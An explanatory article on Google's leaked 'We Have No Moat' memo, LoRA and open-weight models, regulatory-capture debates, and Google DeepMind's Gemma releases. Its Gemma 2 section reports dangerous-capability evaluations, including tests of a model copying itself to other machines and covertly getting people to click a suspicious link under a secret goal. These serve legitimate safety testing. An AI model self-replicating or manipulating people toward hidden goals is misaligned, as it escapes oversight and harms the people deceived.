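# Google's leaked "We Have No Moat" memo, Google DeepMind and open-weight AI models

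## The leaked memo and its argument

"We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI" is an internal Google memo by Luke Sernau, a senior software engineer at the company. The consulting firm SemiAnalysis published it on 4 May 2023. Sernau argued that AI models anyone could download for free were overtaking those of Google and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and that Google should respond by giving away some of its own models. The memo is short, and its evidence comes almost entirely from about seven weeks in the spring of 2023. People on opposite sides of later debates about AI regulation have cited it.

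### Weights, open models and moats

A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. It stores what it has learned in its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts to improve the predictions. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own or a licensed partner's machines, and customers send requests there through a website, an app or an API, which lets other software use the model. According to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all kept their newest models closed in early 2023, ostensibly to control misuse.

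Sernau, like many people in the field, wrote "open source" where "open-weight" would be more exact. Open source strictly requires more than the weights, including a licence that permits use for any purpose. The model at the centre of his memo was licensed only for non-commercial research.

A moat is a lasting advantage that keeps competitors from taking a company's customers. The investor Warren Buffett popularized the term. *A senior Google engineer just referenced Warren Buffett’s decades-old economic moat theory* (Daniel, 2023) listed some common forms: lower costs from scale, patents, a high cost of entry, and a well-known brand. Most of Sernau's argument concerns the cost of entry, which he thought had collapsed.

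### How the memo came out

Someone posted the memo anonymously on a public Discord server and gave permission to republish it. Patel and Ahmad (2023) introduced it for SemiAnalysis in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. They wrote that they had verified the document's authenticity and had only reformatted it and removed links to internal pages. They added that it was one employee's opinion, not Google's, and that neither they nor the other researchers they had asked agreed with it.

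The note published with the memo described its writer only as a researcher within Google. The next day, *‘We have no secret sauce’* (Love, Metz and Alba, 2023), a Bloomberg report carried by Fortune, identified the writer as Sernau. He did not respond to Bloomberg's request for comment, and Google's spokesperson did not comment on the memo's content. Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, later confirmed that the memo was real.

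The memo's dates do not quite fit together. Love and colleagues reported that Sernau posted it on an internal system in early April and that Google employees shared it thousands of times over the following weeks, but the timeline at the end of the published text runs to 15 April. Sernau may have added entries after he first posted the memo. This is a guess, but the body does read like something from early April, since he wrote that "barely a month" had passed since the beginning of March.

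### LLaMA and the spring of 2023

On 24 February 2023 Meta, the owner of Facebook, released a family of language models called LLaMA to researchers who applied for access. The paper *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) described four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion weights (7B to 65B). Meta had trained small models for a long time because a small model costs less to run. The 13B model beat OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, on most benchmarks, and it ran on a single GPU, the type of chip that does most AI computing.

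Within days, a member of the forum 4chan uploaded a file that let anyone download the weights. Vice called it the first public leak of a major technology firm's proprietary AI model. Meta did not deny the leak and filed takedown requests, but said it would continue its open research practices (Fortune, 2023). Sernau dated the leak to 3 March. Love and colleagues put it in February, though news reports from the second week of March described it as only days old.

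People then got LLaMA running on ordinary machines. According to Sernau, Artem Andreenko had it working on a Raspberry Pi, a tiny hobbyist computer, on 12 March, but too slowly to be useful. Six days later Georgi Gerganov ran it at a practical speed on a MacBook's main processor, with no GPU. He used quantization, which stores each weight less precisely. Using 4 bits per weight instead of 16 shrinks the weights of the smallest LLaMA from about 13 gigabytes to a little over 3.

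LLaMA could continue a text, but Meta had not trained it to follow instructions or hold a conversation. In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) at Stanford trained it to follow instructions. They started from 175 human-written examples, used OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to generate 52,000 more for under $500, and then fine-tuned the 7B model, training it further on this smaller dataset. The fine-tuning took three hours on eight GPUs and cost under $100. In a blind comparison judged by the five student authors, Alpaca won 90 times and text-davinci-003 won 89.

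Vicuna came next, from a group spread over several universities. The Vicuna Team (2023) fine-tuned the 13B LLaMA for around $300, using about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. They had another AI model, OpenAI's GPT-4, score each model's answers to 80 questions, with up to ten points per answer. Vicuna scored 638 points to ChatGPT's 693, or 92%. The team called this a "fun and non-scientific evaluation", and Sernau called the method suspect, but he still put the results in a chart near the top of the memo. Willison (2023), in *Leaked Google document*, described the chart, which showed LLaMA at 68%, Alpaca at 76%, Vicuna at 92%, Google's chatbot Bard at 93% and ChatGPT at 100%. Sernau had added labels showing that the three open models appeared two weeks and then one week apart. The second interval looks too short, because Sernau dated Vicuna to 19 March, but the team's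 announcement is dated 30 March, 17 days after Alpaca.

In *Koala*, Geng, Gudibande and colleagues (2023) tested a Berkeley model of the same name that also cost under $100 to train. About 100 crowd workers compared its answers with ChatGPT's, and in more than half of the cases they preferred Koala's or rated the two equal. Sernau's heading for this was that real humans "can't tell the difference", which goes further than the experiment did, because the raters judged only which answer was better, and the researchers had removed all coding questions because crowd workers could not check the answers. Geng and colleagues also warned that small models may pick up the confident style of large ones before they pick up the accuracy. They found that Koala did slightly better when they trained it on ChatGPT's answers alone than when they added other public data, so some of the quality of these free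 models came from the closed ones.

The last entry in the timeline is Open Assistant, for which more than 13,500 volunteers wrote and rated conversations. Sernau quoted figures showing that people preferred its model 48.3% of the time and ChatGPT 51.7%, and presented this as open-source RLHF at ChatGPT's level. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model towards answers that people rate highly. But the model in that comparison had not been trained this way. The project's paper, *OpenAssistant Conversations* (April 2023), reports the figure for a version of Pythia-12B fine-tuned on example conversations, when the RLHF models were still unfinished. The figure comes from 7,042 comparisons and leaves out ties. According to heise online's *OpenAssistant*, it drops to about 40% without some unusually favourable prompts. Pythia did suit Sernau's argument in one respect, because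 its licence was truly open and nobody needed Meta's leaked weights to use it.

These prices of $100 and $300 exclude the cost of training the underlying model. Training the 65B LLaMA took 2,048 GPUs about 21 days, or roughly a million GPU-hours, so someone with a very large budget had to train the model before others could build on it. Sernau thought the dependence on Meta was already ending, because on 28 March the chip company Cerebras had released models it had trained from scratch.

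### LoRA, and why small models might win

The memo's central technique is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu, Shen and colleagues developed at Microsoft (*LoRA*, 2021). Ordinary fine-tuning changes every weight in the model and stores running averages for each one to guide the next change, which takes a great deal of memory. LoRA saves memory by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small add-on.

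Most of a model's weights sit in matrices, large rectangular tables of numbers. LoRA freezes a matrix W and learns a correction to it, which must be the product of two thin matrices, B and A. The adapted model then computes with W + BA. B starts as all zeros, so the adapted model behaves exactly like the original at the start of training.

A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a size that occurs in the 7B LLaMA, has 16,777,216 entries. If the correction has rank 8, B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the total number of entries in A and B as the rank times the sum of inputs and outputs. Here that is 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536, which is 256 times fewer numbers to train and store.

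For a square matrix, the reduction factor equals the width divided by twice the rank, so it grows with the model. GPT-3's matrices are 12,288 wide, and Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough even at that width, a reduction of roughly 3,000 to 6,000 times. Sernau's "up to several thousand" is therefore about right. In one of Hu and colleagues' GPT-3 set-ups, which adapted only some of the matrices, the file saved after fine-tuning shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. The add-on can also be merged into W afterwards, so the adapted model runs as fast as the original.

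According to Sernau's timeline, fine-tuning became possible on a home computer the day Stanford released Alpaca, when Eric Wang used LoRA to do the same training within hours on a single consumer graphics card. Sernau thought this mattered more than Alpaca's weights. People could share the LoRA updates separately from LLaMA, so he considered them independent of Meta's licence.

Sernau based his case against giant models on these updates. An update costs about $100 and takes less than a day, so almost anyone with an idea can make one and share it. Updates can also be combined, so one person can teach the model to follow instructions and others can add dialogue, reasoning or tool use. A single rank-8 update can change a matrix in only eight independent directions, but the rank of a sum can be as large as the ranks added together, so 512 such updates could in principle change a 4,096-wide matrix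 in any way. A company that trains a new giant model from scratch discards its earlier training and every improvement people have made on top of it. Sernau concluded that the accumulated fine-tuning would soon outweigh the small model's disadvantage in size. Willison inferred that Google's ability to pay for enormous training runs would be worth much less than everyone had supposed.

Stacked updates can mathematically reach any change to the matrix, but this doesn't establish that adding together updates from people working without coordination will improve a model. Sernau cited no test of this. His own examples built on one another more loosely. Vicuna and Koala both started again from plain LLaMA. Vicuna's developers reused Alpaca's training code and Koala's reused its data, but neither group built on Alpaca's weights.

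Sernau's second reason for favouring small models was that data quality seemed to matter more than quantity. Many of that spring's projects used small, carefully chosen datasets, often made by selecting the best answers from an existing model. Where Google needed a new design that could not reuse old weights, he recommended distillation, in which a new model learns from an old one's outputs, to preserve as much of the old model's ability as possible.

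### Predictions and advice

The memo contains four predictions:

1. The gap in quality closes fast. Sernau granted Google's models "a slight edge" for the moment, but expected open models to eclipse OpenAI's eventually unless OpenAI changed its stance.
2. Quick work on small models beats size. He thought that looking after some of the largest models in the world actually held Google back, and wanted it to take models of under 20 billion weights seriously.
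3. People will not pay for a restricted model when a free and unrestricted one is comparable in quality.
4. Secrets cannot be kept. Google's researchers regularly left for other companies and took what they knew with them, and now that experiments were cheap, institutions all over the world could find the same things for themselves.

Sernau's precedent was image generation. Stability AI had released Stable Diffusion openly in 2022, and outsiders had built products, marketplaces and user interfaces around it that OpenAI's closed DALL-E never got. Sernau thought DALL-E had become increasingly irrelevant as a result. He wrote that it "remains to be seen" whether language models would go the same way, though he thought the broad structure was the same.

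Sernau thought Meta was the one clear winner so far, which he called a paradox because Meta had got there by losing control of its model. Most outside developers were now building on LLaMA's architecture, so Meta could put their improvements straight into its own products for free. Google was already in a similar position with its Chrome browser and Android phone system. It gave away the open-source code beneath them and kept its influence over the platform on which everyone else built. Sernau wanted Google to do the same with language models by cooperating with outside developers, making it easy to connect their work to Google's, and taking the "uncomfortable" step of publishing the weights of small versions of its own models. That meant giving up some control over how people used them.

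He did not think the control was worth much anyway. He counted responsible release, the question of how to put out a model without enabling its misuse, among the open problems already settled, though he wrote that it was not so much solved as "obviated". Whole websites already offered image models without restrictions, text models would soon follow, and anyone with a forbidden purpose could use one of those.

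U.S. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley drew nearly the opposite lesson from the LLaMA leak. In a June 2023 letter to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, they wrote that a company can update a centralized model when people abuse it, but a model like LLaMA stays available to bad actors permanently once it is out. They asked what risk assessment Meta had done before the release. They also acknowledged that open models could help keep a few corporations from controlling the field.

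## How both sides of the regulatory capture debate used the memo

Blumenthal and Hawley led a Senate hearing on AI regulation on 16 May 2023, twelve days after SemiAnalysis published the memo and a few weeks before they wrote to Zuckerberg. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and one of the three witnesses, suggested that the government license powerful AI models. Some readers of the memo saw this as an attempt at regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules that govern them to their own benefit. Others soon used the memo against companies that wanted fewer rules.

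### Altman's request for licences

Altman proposed a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). A model would have to pass safety tests before release, for example on whether it could copy itself and escape onto the internet, and independent experts would check that it complied.

Senator Jon Ossoff asked where the line should be. Altman said the easiest measure was the amount of computing that goes into a model, but he would rather base the line on what a model could do, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping create new biological agents. He also said the models of 2023 did not need such a scheme.

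Altman said more than once that he did not want to slow down startups, independent researchers or open-source projects. He said the regulatory pressure "should be on us, it should be on Google", and on the few other companies in the lead. But he said smaller developers would still need "to comply with things", because a smaller model could also cause great harm. He did not specify what they would have to comply with. When Senator Cory Booker asked about corporate concentration, Altman saw both dangers and benefits in having few companies at the leading edge, one benefit being that there would be fewer to watch.

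Another witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, brought up regulatory capture by name, warning of rules so burdensome that "only the big players can do it". Altman had just described much the same danger in other words.

### The case that OpenAI wanted a moat

The following week, Techdirt's *Sam Altman Wants The Government To Build Him A Moat* interpreted the request in Altman's testimony, "in combination with the Google memo", as a call for Congress to protect OpenAI from open-source upstarts. It also pointed out that big companies often ask for regulation. In 2018, after a political consultancy obtained the data of nearly 90 million Facebook users, Zuckerberg told senators that he was open to more oversight.

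The argument starts from Sernau's premise that OpenAI had no lasting technical lead. OpenAI also could not win by cutting prices, because rivals were giving their models away. A licensing requirement would help OpenAI by imposing costs that it could pay, with billions of dollars from Microsoft, but a volunteer project could not.

Jeremy Kahn argued in Fortune (2023), on the day of the hearing, that open-source developers would struggle with any licensing regime because they cannot firmly limit how people use their models. Anyone can modify the code and remove the safeguards. If a licence required control over use, an open-weight developer could not get one, however much money it had. Techdirt quoted Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, as saying that a licence to train models would "further concentrate power in the hands of a few". Neither Kahn nor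 Delangue mentioned the memo.

Accusations of regulatory capture continued after the hearing. In 2024, Jai Ramaswamy, chief legal officer of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that the big technology companies had used a series of forums in Congress to push for licences that would largely cut out competitors. His firm backs startups, so it also has a stake in the outcome.

All of this gives OpenAI a motive but doesn't prove that Altman acted on it. A Google engineer wrote the memo, and it contains no evidence of what OpenAI's managers believed about their position. Altman's threshold would also have applied to OpenAI early, since the company was among those closest to it.

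Altman's later testimony doesn't settle the matter. Fortune (2025) reported that when he returned to the Senate in May 2025, he stressed that ill-considered regulation should not slow down American AI. A company would presumably have kept asking for licences whether it was counting on them as a moat or thought them essential to safety. His position had also changed less than it might seem, because in 2023 he had already listed slowing down American industry among the dangers of a new agency.

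### Why the memo also fits the opposite view

Sernau was one engineer, and Futurism reported that a Google spokesperson told NBC the memo contained only one person's thoughts. The memo can't show that Google's leaders, let alone OpenAI's, thought they had no moat.

Sernau also never mentions government regulation in the text that Patel and Ahmad published. He wanted Google to release small models because it would be good business, and he thought that tight control only made the open alternatives more attractive. So a company that has lost its technical lead won't necessarily seek protection from the government, since it can open up its models instead. A company that releases its weights may be doing so for profit.

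Sernau conceded that publishing weights "necessarily means relinquishing some control", which is also the main safety objection to doing it. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has argued that once the weights are out, a developer can no longer revoke access, update the safeguards or prevent misuse. Sernau thought giving up control had no downside, given the free models already available.

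The strength of that reply depends on how capable the free models are. Releasing a new model adds little risk if the free ones can already do whatever it could do for a criminal, but the existence of weaker models doesn't justify releasing a much more capable one. Someone who worries about misuse and someone who wants to protect sales could therefore ask for the same rule, and readers can't use the memo to determine who has which motive.

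### The memo as evidence against open companies

A third group used the memo to argue that openness also strengthens large companies. *Open (For Business)* (Widder, Whittaker and West, 2023) quoted it twice, first for Sernau's remark that Meta was the one clear winner from the LLaMA leak. Meta had already benefited from outsiders' work through PyTorch, its free software for building AI models. Zuckerberg told investors in 2023 that PyTorch had been very valuable because Meta could easily fit other people's work into its systems.

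The second quotation concerned lobbying. While the European Union was writing its AI Act, several organizations wanted lighter treatment for open-source AI. Google warned of "a chilling effect on open collaboration", and the head of GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting site, argued for an exemption. Widder and colleagues asked why large companies were lobbying for projects that were supposed to threaten them. They found the answer in Sernau's line about the value of "owning the ecosystem", and wrote that he had "said the quiet part out loud".

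This is also a charge of self-interested lobbying, but against companies that wanted exemptions. Widder and colleagues also described OpenAI as using regulation as a moat when it opposed licences for models of the current level but favoured them for much more capable ones. They noted that Microsoft stood to gain either way, since GitHub wanted exemptions and OpenAI, which Microsoft had funded, wanted licences.

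Their case depends on costs that Sernau mostly left out. Few companies can afford to train a large model from scratch or run one for millions of people. Alpaca cost little to train, but the Stanford team took its public chatbot offline because hosting it became too expensive and because it made false statements. Widder and colleagues called fine-tuned models "barnacles on the hull of Big Tech". That seems right for products with many users, but less so for someone running LLaMA on a laptop, who needs no cloud company.

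The three researchers returned to the subject in *Why ‘open’ AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (2024). By then they were criticizing two kinds of claim that powerful companies and others used to shape policy: that open AI is good for innovation and democracy, and that it is bad for safety.

The UK's competition regulator, the CMA, cited the memo more narrowly in a September 2023 report on the AI market. One company had told the CMA that providers of open models could compete without the advantages of size. In a footnote, the CMA added that the leaked memo suggested the same, since it described open models as cheaper, easier to customize and less restricted. The report cited the memo twice more, on the doubtful quality of performance tests and on the low cost of LoRA.

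If open models restrain the prices and terms of closed ones, rules that eliminated open models would hurt customers, which supports part of the accusers' case. But the CMA did not accuse anyone of seeking such rules, and it did not treat Sernau's prediction as settled. It reported that open models generally performed worse than the best closed ones and that it was unclear whether fine-tuned open models would stay competitive. It had also heard a concern that companies might use open models to attract developers, then close off the models later.

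### LeCun and Hassabis, October 2023

The dispute became personal just before the UK's AI safety summit in November 2023. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote on X that Hassabis, Altman and Amodei were "doing massive corporate lobbying". He warned that if their "fearmongering campaigns" succeeded, a small number of companies would control AI. In his view, the rules they wanted would regulate open-source AI out of existence.

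Hassabis answered two days later in a CNBC interview, which NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over ‘fearmongering' claim* carried. He denied that Google DeepMind was seeking regulatory capture and said there were probably three kinds of risk to worry about:

1. Near-term harms, such as misinformation, deepfakes and bias.
2. Misuse, where bad actors turn general-purpose systems to harmful ends. Hassabis called this a question of how far the systems spread and who has access to them.
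3. The longer-term risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or surpass people at every task. Here the problem is to keep the systems controllable and to give them goals that they stick to.

Hassabis wanted the discussion to start before these dangers were imminent. The second risk concerns open weights most directly, because a developer can't choose who downloads them. But his answer was about why regulation might be needed, not LeCun's complaint about who would benefit from it, so both men could have been right.

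Meta, LeCun's employer, had its own interest in the outcome. In their letter to Zuckerberg, Blumenthal and Hawley noted that LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, had called open models key to the company's commercial success. Meta released Llama 2 for commercial use in July 2023, but the CMA noted that the licence excluded companies with more than 700 million monthly users and restricted use of the model's outputs to improve other language models.

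Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, made an accusation like LeCun's the same week, saying that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open source and were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, replied that he had left Google "so that I could speak freely about the existential threat". Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023) also quoted LeCun's response that Hinton was "inadvertently" helping companies that wanted to protect their business.

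With that word, LeCun gave up any claim that Hinton was insincere. That makes his charge harder to rebut, because Hinton's departure from Google is good evidence of what Hinton believes but has no bearing on whom a rule would help. None of the men cited the memo in the exchange.

### Hassabis's standards body

In July 2026, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, by Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a US body to test the most capable models. It would be based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that polices American stockbrokers under government oversight. The AI industry would probably provide most of the funding, so that the body could hire leading experts and pay for large-scale testing. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open source.

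The body would set thresholds on a group of benchmarks and update them regularly. Any model that reached them would count as "Frontier-class", whether it was open or closed and wherever it was made. At first, developers would voluntarily share these models up to 30 days before release, to be tested for deception and for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology. Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier models might have to pass them before deployment in the US. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers. Models below the thresholds, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt.

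In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, Hassabis said he wanted independent members to hold a majority on the board and hoped to have the body working before the end of 2026. The month before, the US government had frozen Anthropic's strongest models with an export-control order and released them after two and a half weeks of negotiation. Hassabis called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call". A company might well prefer predictable tests to sudden orders like this, and so have a commercial reason to support regulation that has nothing to do with shutting out rivals.

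Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, praised the plan. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* then restated the old objection that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already had the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complex certification process, while startups and open-source developers would find it much harder. Critics feared that the result would be regulatory capture.

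Hassabis's terms answer this for most small developers, because a startup whose model falls below the thresholds would have nothing to certify. Fixed thresholds would catch more and more small and open developers as models improved, but Hassabis wanted the body to keep updating them as AI capabilities advanced, which should spare most small developers. But if the thresholds rise with the best models, an open model with the capabilities Hassabis feared could come out late enough to be exempt. He told Axios that within 18 months, open models beyond any government's control could have today's hacking capabilities and pose far graver biological and nuclear threats.

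The same rules would also burden open-weight developers more than Google. Hassabis wanted developers to help fix serious vulnerabilities found after release. Google can change a model that runs on its own machines, but the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a new version and hope that people switch. Kahn made the same point in 2023. This unequal burden is evidence of capture only if the danger is small, because if the danger is real, the heavier burden falls on the models that are harder to correct.

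The provisions on who runs the body are more open to criticism. The leading developers would probably supply most of the money, and the body would consult them on its first tests. An independent majority on the board would limit their influence, and Hassabis wanted the body eventually to write its own secret tests. But the companies with the most at stake would have helped design the early tests, which would determine what "frontier" meant.

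Amodei wanted something stricter, a federal agency that could block a release from the start. Altman preferred a US-led international forum that would certify countries and companies. Later in July, Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning officials in Washington about powerful open-weight models, and that critics including David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, again saw a risk of regulatory capture. The two companies backed different rules in Massachusetts. Anthropic had endorsed a bill that required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months and let the state's attorney general sue companies that failed to comply. OpenAI endorsed a version without those requirements.

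## What Hassabis said about releasing models, and what Google released

Hassabis was already urging care over open release before the memo appeared, and he ran Google DeepMind while it published four generations of open-weight models called Gemma. Google built these small models from the research behind Gemini, its closed flagship family. The first generation's technical report names Hassabis as an executive sponsor, and the fourth lists him as a contributor, so it is fair to check his statements against the Gemma releases.

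### Hassabis's statements, 2023 to 2026

In March 2023, two months before SemiAnalysis published the memo, Hassabis said in Axios' *AI leader says field's new territory is promising but risky* that "it's not the case that open sourcing is a panacea." DeepMind had already open-sourced a version of AlphaFold, its program for predicting protein shapes, and he thought such releases sped up science. But he wanted developers to study a system before deciding when and how to release it.

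That July, Nilay Patel asked Hassabis about the memo in *Inside Google's big AI shuffle* (Patel, 2023), an interview for The Verge. Hassabis said he thought the memo was real. He had not read it in detail but disagreed with its conclusions, and he was confident that Google would keep producing the field's next breakthroughs. When Patel asked whether this was the moat, Hassabis replied that he didn't "really think about it as moats". His answers don't fully address Sernau's argument that Google could not keep its breakthroughs to itself.

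In his answer about the memo, Hassabis had also given two reasons for limiting what a company releases: "Obviously commercial ones but also safety questions about access to these very powerful systems." On safety, he worried about people who lacked the skill to build such a system but could adapt one that had already been released. He called the problem "quite theoretical till now" and expected it to become very important as models grew more capable.

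On Google DeepMind's own podcast in 2024, Hassabis said that openness was almost always good, but that technology with both peaceful and harmful uses was an exception. A company can cut off a bad actor who is using a closed model, but he called publishing the weights "a one-way door". He thought openness was fine for the models of the day but might become dangerous in two to four years, or once systems could act more independently. One answer, he suggested, was for laboratories to publish only models that were about a year behind the frontier, and he thought Google DeepMind would probably do this. He didn't commit to it, but Gemma can be judged against that standard.

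At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Hassabis told Axios that Google was a "huge proponent of open science and open source", which "clearly" made progress go faster. He also asked how anyone could stop bad actors from using general-purpose technology for harm. He expected companies to build powerful agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) because they would be useful, but he thought that usefulness would also make them more dangerous in the wrong hands.

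In July 2026, Hassabis warned that open models could have dangerous hacking, biological and nuclear capabilities within 18 months. This is consistent with the podcast, since 18 months from then is January 2028, inside the window he gave in 2024. He also stressed to Axios that the major laboratories' future closed models would be dangerous too.

Hassabis stepped down as chief executive on 5 August 2026, in a reorganization that followed delayed models and several prominent departures, according to Nolan's *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026). He became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet. Free Press Journal's *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul* (2026) identified Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had also sponsored the first Gemma, as the laboratory's new head.

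### The Gemma models

| Generation | Release | Sizes (number of weights) | Licence | Dangerous-capability results in the technical report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 | February 2024 | 2B, 7B | Google's own terms | None |
| Gemma 2 | June 2024 | 2B, 9B, 27B | Google's own terms | Hacking, weapons knowledge, self-copying, persuasion |
| Gemma 3 | March 2025 | 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | Google's own terms | Weapons knowledge |
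| Gemma 4 | April 2026 | 2.3B to 31B | Apache 2.0 | None |

When Google announced Gemma 3, it said developers had downloaded Gemma models more than 100 million times. One developer may download several versions, or the same one repeatedly, so this figure doesn't measure the number of users.

The largest Gemma 4 model is small enough for a home computer. Its weights take up 64 gigabytes at full precision, but *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (El Abd, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) lists a quantized version at 19.2 gigabytes, which fits on a high-end consumer graphics card. Another Gemma 4 model has 26 billion weights but uses only 3.8 billion of them at each step, so it runs faster.

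Until Gemma 4, anyone who used a Gemma model had to accept Google's terms, which banned certain uses. Developers who distributed a Gemma model, or one they had made from it, had to pass on the same restrictions. Google also reserved the right to restrict use that it believed broke the terms.

The Apache 2.0 licence, a standard one for open-source software, has no list of banned uses. Anyone can run, alter or sell the model for any legal purpose if they keep the licence and copyright notices and mark the files they change. The copyright permission is permanent and irrevocable. A business that builds on Gemma 4 therefore doesn't have to impose Google's rules on its own customers, or worry that Google will decide it has broken them. This comes closer to what "open source" strictly means, though Google still hasn't published the training data.

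Google lost little practical control over criminals by making this change. Mesnard, Hardin and colleagues (2024) had already admitted in *Gemma* that Google could not prevent bad actors from fine-tuning the first generation for malicious purposes, whatever the terms said. A contract is unlikely to deter someone who does this on a private computer. The old terms would have mattered more to companies with lawyers, the users Google had most to gain from attracting.

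CellGemma, which predicts how human cells will respond to drugs and genetic changes, shows what outsiders can gain from a small open model. Azizi and Barral (2026) announced it in *CellGemma* on 1 December 2026. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's CellGemma Predicts How Cells React to Drugs*, reported that Google built it on a Gemma 4 model with about 4.5 billion effective weights, partly so that researchers could run it without sending sensitive data to outside servers. It has an Apache 2.0 licence.

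The test concerned CAR T therapy, which uses altered immune cells to attack cancer cells that carry a particular marker. It works poorly on many solid tumours, partly because their cells don't show enough of the marker. According to *New Google open model speeds cancer research* (Ortiz, 2026), Google used CellGemma to screen nearly 20,000 genes and 15,000 drugs for ways to increase one such marker. AlternativeTo's *CellGemma predicts cancer cell responses to candidate treatments* (2026) reported that drugs the model had ranked highly did increase the marker on thyroid cancer cells in the laboratory, and that the immune cells then killed cancer cells they had not been able to clear alone.

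### What Google tested before release

Mesnard and colleagues wrote that their emphasis on safety came from "the irreversible nature of this release". They published scores for toxicity, bias and truthfulness, and said Google might try longer testing or staggered releases as models became more capable. Their main argument for publishing the weights was that more capable systems were already accessible, so Gemma would have a "negligible effect" on the overall risk from AI.

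This argument was now part of Google's official safety case, and Sernau had made a bolder version of it in the memo. The argument becomes less reassuring as more developers use it, because each can point to the others' releases while the whole group's models keep getting more capable.

The most detailed tests came with the second generation. In *Gemma 2*, Riviere, Pathak and colleagues (2024) again called the release irreversible and expected a negligible effect, but this time they tested for abilities that could contribute to extreme harm. In one set of hacking exercises, the model had to break into a simulated server and retrieve a secret. Gemma 2 27B solved 34 of the 76 exercises. An earlier 7B Gemma model made for coding solved 12, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, then one of Google's best closed models, solved 62. Gemma 2 27B solved one of 13 exercises in a harder set that Google had written, and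 none of 13 from a third source.

Another test checked whether Gemma 2 could copy itself to other machines and acquire the resources to keep running. It completed 22 of 45 intermediate steps but none of the ten tasks, the easiest of which was installing a Bitcoin wallet. Riviere and colleagues also rated its knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards as low.

The persuasion results were more mixed. After a role-played chat, 80% of participants said they felt a personal connection with the model. In a separate experiment, the model was given a secret goal and got 34% of people to click a suspicious link. But it was bad at convincing people of false answers to factual questions, while human persuaders shifted people's beliefs by 23%. On most of these tests, the open Gemma 2 did about as well as Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much stronger closed model.

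Google published fewer dangerous-capability results for the third generation. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) gives only one, from a multiple-choice test of weapons-related knowledge, on which the models again scored low. Google reasoned that thorough tests of a more capable model often give enough assurance about a less capable one, so it could reserve detailed tests for models that seemed to carry a higher risk.

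El Abd and colleagues wrote that Gemma 4 went through the same safety evaluations as Gemini. They reported few violations of Google's content policies, even without filters, but gave no results for hacking, weapons or self-copying. Their report omits the earlier warnings that release is irreversible, but keeps a promise to share models only when Google is confident that the benefits "significantly outweigh" the foreseeable risks.

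Relying on tests of a larger model makes some sense, because a small model that is worse at everything shouldn't be more dangerous. But Google can release a closed model with some dangerous abilities if it has enough safeguards, such as filters, monitoring and the power to close accounts. Users of an open-weight model can remove or avoid all of these, so a Gemma model may not be safe enough to release even if a Gemini model with similar abilities is.

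### Whether the releases were a year behind

One way to measure an open model's lag is to count the months between its release and that of the closed model it equals. The first Gemma was well over a year behind by this measure. Its 7B version scored 64.3% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge on which Gemini Ultra had already passed the human expert level of 89.8%.

Gemma 2's lag is harder to estimate. On Arena, a site where people compare answers from two anonymous models, Gemma 2 27B scored 1218, above the March 2023 version of GPT-4 (1186) but below the November 2023 version (1250). Its lag in June 2024 was therefore between about 8 and 15 months.

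But Gemma 2 beat Gemini 1.0 Ultra on the 76 hacking exercises, of which Ultra solved 28. *Gemini* (2023) had described Ultra as Google's most capable model only six months earlier. Ultra did better on the harder set, solving three exercises to Gemma's one, though these numbers are small. Still, an open model had outperformed a recent flagship on a test of the kind of ability that worried Hassabis. He hadn't yet proposed the one-year delay on the podcast, so Google wasn't breaking a promise by releasing Gemma 2.

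Google described Gemma 3 27B as comparable to Gemini 1.5 Pro. The lag was 13 months counting from that model's introduction in February 2024, or six months counting from the improved version Google released in September 2024.

Gemma 4 came out in April 2026, about five months after Gemini 3, and shares some of its research, but was far less capable. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many academic subjects, Gemma 4 31B scored 19.5% without tools, while Gemini 3 Pro had scored 37.5%. Gemma 4 31B was much closer to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 18.8% when Google introduced it in March 2025. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Gemma 4 31B scored 84.3% and the March 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 84.0%.

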